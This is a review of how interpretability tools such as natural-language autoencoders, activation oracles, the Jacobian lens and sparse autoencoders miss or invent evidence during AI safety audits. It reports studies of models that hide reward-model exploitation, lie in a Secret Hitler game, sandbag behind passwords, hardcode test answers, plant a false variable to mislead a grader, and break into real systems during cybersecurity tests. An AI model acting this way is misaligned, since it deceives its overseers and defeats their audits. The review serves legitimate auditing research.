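An attribution graph uses error nodes to mark what it doesn't explain, but an NLA has no equivalent. Its prompt always asks for four or five snippets, so an activation that the verbalizer can barely interpret gets about as much text as one it interprets well. The verbalizer fills the remaining text with invented details, which can keep a reader from noticing that something is missing.

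To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model then extracted the claims about the text from each description and checked them. For a passage from an article on Korean historical records, a claim about the theme might be that the passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A claim about an entity might be that it mentions a particular king, and a claim about a detail might be that it contains a certain quotation.

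| Type of claim | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Named entity | 28% |
| Specific detail | 24% |

The false claims were usually related to the subject of the passage. For the Korean passage, the NLA named a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. A mistake like this is harder to spot than nonsense because a well-informed reader would expect to find it.

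During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level while FVE rose, and the quality of the writing declined. The reconstructor helps somewhat in finding false claims, because deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. But the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

These percentages apply only to claims about the text, which readers can check directly. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a trap", for which no one has a comparable error rate. Such claims could be more reliable than claims about details of the text, since a suspicion is more like a theme than a quotation, or less reliable, since the initial training relied on another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking.

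### High scores from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Anthropic tested whether an NLA would correct the guesses used at the start of its training if they were wrong. They used Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their normally trained NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, close to the 0.75 that Anthropic had obtained with five times as many documents.

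They first had Claude end every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. Praise of Carthage mixed into the guesses lasted a little longer, but after 200 steps it remained in only 0.6 percent of descriptions.

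The researchers then told Claude to make its guesses false. After training, they had a newer Claude model compare the NLA's statements with 1,000 passages and score each statement as true, false or partly true.

| Initial guesses | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True statements before | True statements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

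The NLA that started from false guesses rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, so their FVE scores differed little, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning raised FVE but made the statements less accurate.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true elements may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If a verbalizer always described passages about dogs as recipes, the reconstructor could learn that "recipe" means dogs. Anthropic's paraphrasing test wouldn't detect such a code, because a French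 translation would still describe a recipe. The rabbit experiment is better evidence against such a code in Opus 4.6, since changing "rabbit" to "mouse" produced rhymes about a mouse.

The replication was limited to one small, fairly old model and a small set of documents, and it relied on an automated judge. Even its normal NLA made far fewer true statements than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so the 99.3 percent figure doesn't indicate how often an NLA for a leading model is wrong. The experiment also deliberately started from false guesses, which no developer would do. It still shows, at least for this model, that a high FVE doesn't mean the text is accurate. The Opus 4.6 NLA supports the same conclusion, because its statements were much more accurate than those of the Qwen NLA despite a lower FVE of 0.61.

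### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA determines what its description covers, so the description may omit the property an auditor cares about. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents the conversation as a test. Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for example because the prompt includes an instruction to discuss quantum mechanics.

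Asking a specific question about the activations avoids one kind of omission, but makes the result depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles from their Opus 4.6 verbalizer and tested them on cases where the model had deliberately given a wrong answer. They could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Simple changes like this moved scores on their tests by as much as 10 percent in either direction. An auditor who asks only one question may get a reassuring answer because of how the question was phrased.

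The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Such fabrications are harder to detect than an NLA's because the question suggests a plausible answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can answer yes without finding anything in the activation. An NLA's mention of Russian is stronger evidence because no question suggested it.

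Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their oracles on one narrow set of questions and think this probably made both faults worse. Broader training may reduce them, but it would still depend on cases with known answers, and researchers have few of those for hidden goals or deception.

### The Jacobian lens

A third kind of readout produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at one token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and every later one, then average over 1,000 prompts:

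$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$.

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. An auditor normally looks at the highest-scoring tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted, but the lens displayed words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done". In safety tests, the lens sometimes displayed "fake" or "fictional". Ablating the representations of these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

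The lens uses fixed arithmetic instead of a second language model, so it can't make up a quotation. But its vocabulary is limited to single tokens, so a concept such as "safety test" could appear only as "safety" and "test", and a reader would have to guess that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. They also found that readouts from roughly the first third of the model's layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

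Averaging over prompts removes more, because a direction's opposite effects in different contexts cancel out. Gurnee and colleagues average to find representations that the model can generally put into words, rather than ones that affect a word in a single context. Much of the model's processing lies outside this set. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence about behaviour that doesn't require such reasoning.

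*R-Lens*, a later version, changes how errors propagate in the calculation, which gave clearer readouts in early layers and revealed relevant concepts that the original lens had missed entirely. In October 2026, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and combines the averages using learned weights. The weights mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out tokens that seem spurious. It found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, so the filtering appears worthwhile. But someone who sees only the filtered list can't tell whether a missing word scored low or was filtered out.

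Evidence from outside Anthropic is still limited. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the lens did worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output step directly to an earlier activation. This is weak evidence because the replication used a very old model and only 30, then 150, text sequences instead of about 1,000. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses. It predicts many false positives and doesn't expect the lens to flag everything important, but adds that almost no existing interpretability method meets that standard.

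### How developers read the output

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge these faults. To reduce their effect, they read NLA descriptions for themes instead of individual claims, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. The accuracy results support the preference for themes, although about a third of claims about themes were unsupported. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text, they also found that recurring claims were more likely to be true.

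Both habits guard against invented claims but risk more omissions. A careful reader would discount a suspicion that appears at only one token, because it looks like an invention. In the evaluation-awareness test, however, a single mention among 50 tokens was enough to count. Those tokens were also spread randomly across long responses, so there was little opportunity to check whether neighbouring tokens agreed.

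Checking specific findings with other methods has worked well. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any obvious cue. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

In another case from the same audit, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed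 the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on the absence of earlier references to deception in a readout of a single layer. The attribution graph doesn't test whether the model planned to deceive.

Demand for these tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cited a similar decline in how well people can monitor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey argued that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations.

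## Where omissions have misled safety audits

An omission misleads an audit if a model has a dangerous property, the tool's output doesn't show it, and the auditor therefore concludes it is absent. Researchers can confirm this only when they already know what the model does, so the strongest evidence comes from audits of models with planted flaws. Cases where a tool missed a behaviour that everyone could see are weaker evidence, because nobody relied on the tool. There is no public case of a developer deploying a dangerous model because an interpretability summary left something out, although such a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

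### A hidden objective missing from the dictionary

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) provides the best-documented example. Its model organism, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so. The training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. To win the auditing game, an auditor had to find the motive behind these quirks as well as the quirks.

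Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. People can't repeat the task once they know the answer, so Anthropic's researchers later gave it to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had developed the agent on this same task, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

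Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The model and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference in the SAE probably caused the failure. This is the closest any public result comes to showing that a gap in a dictionary made an audit fail.

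The comparison doesn't establish what was missing. The first SAE may have helped because it had learned a feature for reward-model bias. It may also have helped because the example passages for its features came from the invented documents, so an agent browsing the features was in effect searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility as a concern. If it is right, the agents with the other SAE lacked incriminating passages rather than a feature.

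In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with an SAE and an NLA, both trained only on generic text. Their auditing agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original study. The SAE gave the agents features for single quirks, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The last two rows below show the success rates Anthropic gives for agents that couldn't search the model's training data.

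| Study | Tools besides chat | Runs that found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, single agent | Interpretability and training-data search | 13% |
| 2025, findings of many agents pooled | Interpretability and training-data search | 42% |
| 2026, no training data | NLA | 12–15% |
| 2026, no training data | Other tools, including the generic SAE | Under 3% |

The rates from the two years aren't directly comparable, because the agents, their software and the grading all differed. In 2026 the researchers changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier grader had undervalued. The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage, so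 the test is realistic. But it doesn't show that describing activations in text is better than listing features when both methods start from the same knowledge.

Even with the NLA, at least 85 percent of runs failed, so one unsuccessful run would be very weak evidence that a model had no such objective.

Agents can also overlook evidence they have access to. Those that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the training data. The first group often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further benefit. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

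*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and found a different kind of gap. The replication used a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its features, number 30277, fired on those documents and also when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, recommending films or using unnecessary decimal places. In the original Llama, however, it fired mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who read a label based on the original model would probably have ignored the feature.

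In this replication the dictionary did contain a relevant feature, but its usual meaning was not enough to infer its new role in the altered model. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the hidden objective, and they found the feature by ranking activations on prompts from the model's own training data. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

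### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, because a single model can't show how often tools miss things in general. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations on AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods. The stronger method also penalised confessions directly.

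An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This test is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

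| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

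None of the three best tools looks inside the model. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. On models that had learned from documents with the weaker concealment training, the five tools that read or alter activations had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Agents found these models' behaviours in only 22.2 percent of runs, averaged over all tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

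Some of these failures may come from what the SAE tool leaves out. It records activations on 50 generic prompts at a single layer and returns the 50 strongest features at each token. Another model then discards tokens whose features don't share a theme, on the assumption that they are noise. One of the planted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. If none of the 50 prompts mentions Anthropic, the tool is unlikely to record that behaviour. None of the tools that use activations helped with this behaviour. When the researchers had the model write users' messages instead, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker concealment training.

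In other runs the tool did return the evidence, but the agent didn't use it. One set of models hardcodes the expected test results for impossible programming problems and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoded answers, which a better SAE dictionary wouldn't have fixed.

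The clearest sign that an incomplete summary can cause an audit to miss a behaviour comes from Petri, an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model and doesn't use its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with its 106 standard scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. One of the planted behaviours was withholding information from users who might harm animals. Agents found it in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 when they also had the summaries.

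These agents could have asked about animals, but those that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. The researchers compared the same agent on the same models with and without the summaries, so the summaries almost certainly caused the decline. The summaries also helped agents find another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. An interpretability summary could plausibly have the same two effects, drawing attention to what it contains and away from everything else.

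SAEs did help in one case. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, it succeeded in 14 runs.

AuditBench is limited evidence about current audits. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a more capable agent might use the tools better. AuditBench also suggests that narrow training on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually. Real audits could therefore miss things more or less often than the low success rates imply.

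### Deception labels that stayed silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines what SAE features do when a model lies. It adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The model receives an invented record of five rounds and is told that it is the secret leader of the Fascists. In the sixth round, two other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

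All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at Gemma 2 features whose labels related to deception. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. An auditor who watched the other four would have seen little sign of lies that were obvious in the transcripts.

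The researchers also adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. The model kept lying when they turned features related to deception all the way down, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it mentioning bananas. An appendix lists a few exceptions to the deception result. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing, and turning up a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have.

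These results are good evidence that a search for labels containing "deception" can fail. The most likely cause is the labels. A feature that fires on stories about betrayal may have little to do with a model's own lies, even if its label describes the stories well. Many labels also describe their features poorly. *Automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38 percent of the explanations for the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 SAE failed in identifiable ways. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't search the whole dictionary for features that distinguish lies from honest answers in the game, so their result doesn't show that the dictionary lacked one.

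The second task seems to support the idea that the labels were the problem. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or refused. When they ignored the labels, the SAE feature activations formed separate clusters for trading and refusing. They take this as a sign that unlabelled activations can reveal information missing from the labels.

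The two tasks differ in too many other ways for that comparison to work. The second task separates responses that trade from responses that refuse, and a model can do either without lying. The features that best distinguished the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which suggests that they responded to the text of a trade order. The researchers also picked these features because their average activations differed between the groups, and didn't report how well the features would classify new responses. With about 65,000 features to choose from, some would differ by chance. A fairer test would have applied the same method to lies and honest answers in the first game.

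The design also limits what the study can show about lying. The prompt begins with "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN" and adds that winning is the model's only concern. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents any claim about spontaneous deception. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the phrase "at least once" hides large differences in how often the models lied. Grok 3, for example, lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

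The paper's subtitle, "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", is much broader than its evidence. The researchers tested public SAEs for two model families and didn't try probes or any tool that describes activations in text. Some of their examples also show that a simpler safety method, reading the model's reasoning, would have worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it could lie because the system had no way to check. Nobody in the study audited a model or wrongly cleared one. The study shows that certain labels missed a known behaviour, which is useful to know but weaker evidence than a failed audit.

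### People who reached the wrong conclusion

Human auditors reached wrong conclusions in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming.

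In this first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, vary prompts and use probes trained to detect deception, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones as underperforming.

The paper puts the blame mainly on the blue team's heavy reliance on transcripts and prompting, not on interpretability. The red team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model closely, so their mistakes looked genuine, while the normal models' odd habits looked suspicious. The deception probes correctly pointed to one underperforming model, but the odd habits also set off false alarms. The blue team found the probe results hard to interpret and check, and so hard to trust.

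The blue team did not use SAEs in the game, so nothing an SAE left out can explain the missed model. The researchers tried SAEs only afterwards, when they knew the answers. In a summary of the work, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that probes and SAEs can be "fragile and easily confused, leading to false negatives". The warning is reasonable, but the probe errors that the paper reports from the game are false positives.

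In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correct answer from a test restored full performance on that test in every underperforming model. This exposed the model the team had missed. But the training sometimes improved normal models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

The researchers say they can't estimate detection rates because the study had one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. The models may also have been unusually hard to catch. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the study, points out that a password lets a model underperform without reasoning about when to do so. A model that decided on its own to underperform would probably need to reason about it, and an auditor might be able to read that reasoning.

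In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue and tested whether several kinds of explanation, including heat maps, would expose it. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also made some classifiers appear to rely on a planted cue when they didn't.

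In the blurred-background case, the omission probably comes from using a heat map, which can mark the background as important but can't show whether the blur, the colour or an object there matters. Someone who already suspected the blur could test it, but others might see nothing unusual. The study covers image classifiers and older explanation methods, so it doesn't provide an error rate for people reading SAE features or NLA descriptions.

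### Interpretability in audits of released models

Real audits are harder to assess because nobody knows everything they should have found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, including in the case of the rigged calculator, where the model reported its own correct answer instead of the tool's wrong one. Automated behavioural tests, not interpretability, had already shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. The researchers then used NLAs and an attribution graph to find out why.

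Both methods indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the original question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. The agreement is stronger evidence than either method alone, because an invented detail in an NLA description is unlikely to reappear as a feature in a graph.

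The published explanation doesn't cover the model's motive, which the instructions make harder to judge. They said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately. A user who saw only the answer 491 would not have known that the tool had returned something else. The published case explains the behaviour in only one transcript, so it can't show how often the model misreports results or whether the reason is always the same.

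Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose much more about the coverage of their measurements of whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They state how many tokens they sampled, how they chose them, what counted as a positive result and how often real conversations produced one. They also call their rule for combining the 50 tokens arbitrary and report that the method undercounted suspicion in the blackmail test. These details let readers see gaps they could not find from a percentage alone. For example, the sample excluded tool calls, but in a test of destructive coding the harmful act would often be a tool call. The measurement may therefore leave out the moment when the model's suspicion matters most.

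This doesn't show that Anthropic wrongly cleared Opus 4.6. The undercount affected one measurement in a larger audit, and the model had stated its suspicion in that test, so the researchers could still see it. To show that an omission led to a wrongful clearance, someone would have to discover the flaw after release, find the summary that left it out and prove that the developer relied on that summary. The last step is especially hard because developers usually weigh interpretability alongside many behavioural tests. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that no omission has led to a wrongful clearance.

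### What behavioural tests miss and partial tools find

Behavioural tests also leave large gaps, so dropping interpretability because it is incomplete would not make an audit complete. In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat with the models failed in 64.5 percent of runs. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, another agent held hundreds of test conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Two prompting tricks revealed information about reward-model bias in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked in the replication on Llama 3.3 70B.

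Incomplete tools have also found real problems. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a training task in which the model had to write a script without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. NLA descriptions described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The model had written nothing about misleading a grader, so reading the script would have revealed the false statement but not the model's apparent reason for including it.

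The researchers reproduced something similar with Opus 4.6 by asking for a random odd number while including a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often. Small changes to the prompt alter the effect, and it doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service, but the steering result is good evidence that the NLA descriptions reflected a real cause of the model's behavior.

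NLAs were also useful in a less artificial case, in which Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The researchers checked five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In each one, the NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before it appeared in the answer, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers didn't need the NLA to reveal everything in the activations, because they suspected faulty training examples and could look for them in the training data.

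Reading a model's activations doesn't always add something to reading the transcript. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models, edited the prompts to find out what caused them, and asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools may have missed the causes, the agents may have failed to use what the tools returned, or the transcript may already have contained everything useful.

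Audits can succeed with incomplete methods when a model makes little effort to hide its aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would detect current Claude models if they were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The detection rate is uncertain because the test included only five models, and the result doesn't extend to a model that hides its aims, like the one trained to exploit reward models.

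## What a report should disclose

Existing rules for reporting safety tests are too general to require the level of detail that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave about their sampling. Detailed standards for reporting interpretability results are still proposals.

### Rules in force and proposals

Some machine-learning conferences require authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about limitations. The completed checklist in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points readers to the important assumption that features in the paper's artificial benchmark occur independently, unlike those in real networks. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should state strong assumptions and consider what would happen if they were false. But the guidance covers papers of every kind, so it doesn't require particular figures such as a pruning threshold, and authors may answer that they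 haven't discussed their limitations.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to give EU regulators documentation of their evaluations of the most capable models. The documentation must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder to present only favourable cases, but inputs and outputs can't show what an SAE left out. Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model, but they largely decide which interpretability results to include.

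Guidance for outside evaluators is just as general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, has issued best practices for third-party evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, has described how its members use them. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a standard for testing AI but doesn't expect its draft to recommend specific methods, because methods are changing too fast. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard defines a rigorous AI audit. Brundage (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

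*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs one task. A third study found both partly right, but the first two had used methods too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on random or complete slices of data, report negative cases, run each method on a baseline where it should fail, and confirm results by intervening in the model. For SAEs, they recommend checking whether a feature fires on all the text its label describes, and whether absorption explains the failures. They cite a precedent in biology, the MIAME standard, which sets the minimum information a report of a microarray experiment must contain. They also warn against trusting such guidelines before researchers have tried them.

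Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose requiring a paper to state whether its claim is causal, how the evidence identifies the cause, which assumptions this requires, how at least one of them held up when tested, and how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Many SAE studies assume that the dictionary contains every feature that matters. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

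None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding. In a second check, two people coded 30 papers and also found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed one in the body of a paper. The ten-paper check is therefore better evidence. It suggests that well-known papers commonly lack such a section, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens across the field.

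Barez and colleagues would judge every method on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people understand the result. Méloux and colleagues call for researchers to routinely report stability measures, such as how much a circuit changes when they resample the prompts.

### A disclosure for each omission

No adopted rule requires the disclosures in the table below. Lan and colleagues propose versions of a few, including random examples and tests of whether features fire when they should. The rest are inferences from how each tool loses information, and the costs are rough judgements.

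| Omission | Number or exhibit that would expose it | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak activations | Random passages from each part of a feature's activation range, with the share of firings in each part | A few hundred passages to judge per feature | Text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature |
| Failures to fire | Share of known examples of the concept that activate the feature | A labelled test set for each concept | Kinds of example absent from the test set |
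| Negative values | Labels for both ends of a neuron's range, and total contributions for and against the output | Up to twice the labelling | Features that other features kept off |
| Suppressed features | Features active on a contrasting prompt but not on the audited one | A second prompt for each case | Features that are off on both prompts |
| Rare concepts | Sources and size of the SAE's training text, number of live features, and examples of the audited concept in that text | Low if the developer kept records | Whether the SAE learned the concept |
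| Reconstruction error | FVE on the audited prompts, and the score of a probe trained on the error | Low for FVE, but the probe needs labelled examples | Properties that nobody probed for |
| Pruned components | Thresholds, with the shares of nodes, edges and influence removed | Almost none | Whether the removed components matter in combination |
| Effects through attention | Ablations repeated with attention free to change | One more set of runs | How a feature redirects attention |
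| Unread activations | Tokens and layers read, as shares of the total, and the rule for choosing them | Almost none | What the unread activations contain |
| Gaps and inventions in text readouts | Error rate on checkable statements, and repeated descriptions of the same activation | Extra model calls | Accuracy of statements about the model's thoughts |
| Effects hidden by an average | Share of prompts on which the effect went each way | Almost none | Why the prompts differ |
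| Unsuccessful searches | Number of features, graphs and prompts examined | Records kept from the start | What a different search would have found |

A report should give the SAE's reconstruction error on the audited prompts. If an SAE has an FVE of 0.96 on 98 percent of text and 0.45 on the other 2 percent, its overall FVE is still about 0.95, assuming the activations vary equally in both. If an auditor is studying disguised requests for malware, all of the audited prompts may fall in that 2 percent.

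Mazur and colleagues show that much of this can be disclosed in a few sentences. They report their pruning thresholds, where the attribution went, and how they searched for their case studies. They looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. Without these figures, a reader might assume that almost any graph yields a clear mechanism.

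Coverage figures are also useful outside interpretability. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

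Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as severe. Because Anthropic gives both numbers, readers can see that Claude reviewed only about 2 percent of the transcripts and that the conclusion about the rest depends on the first scan.

### Removing everything the explanation leaves out

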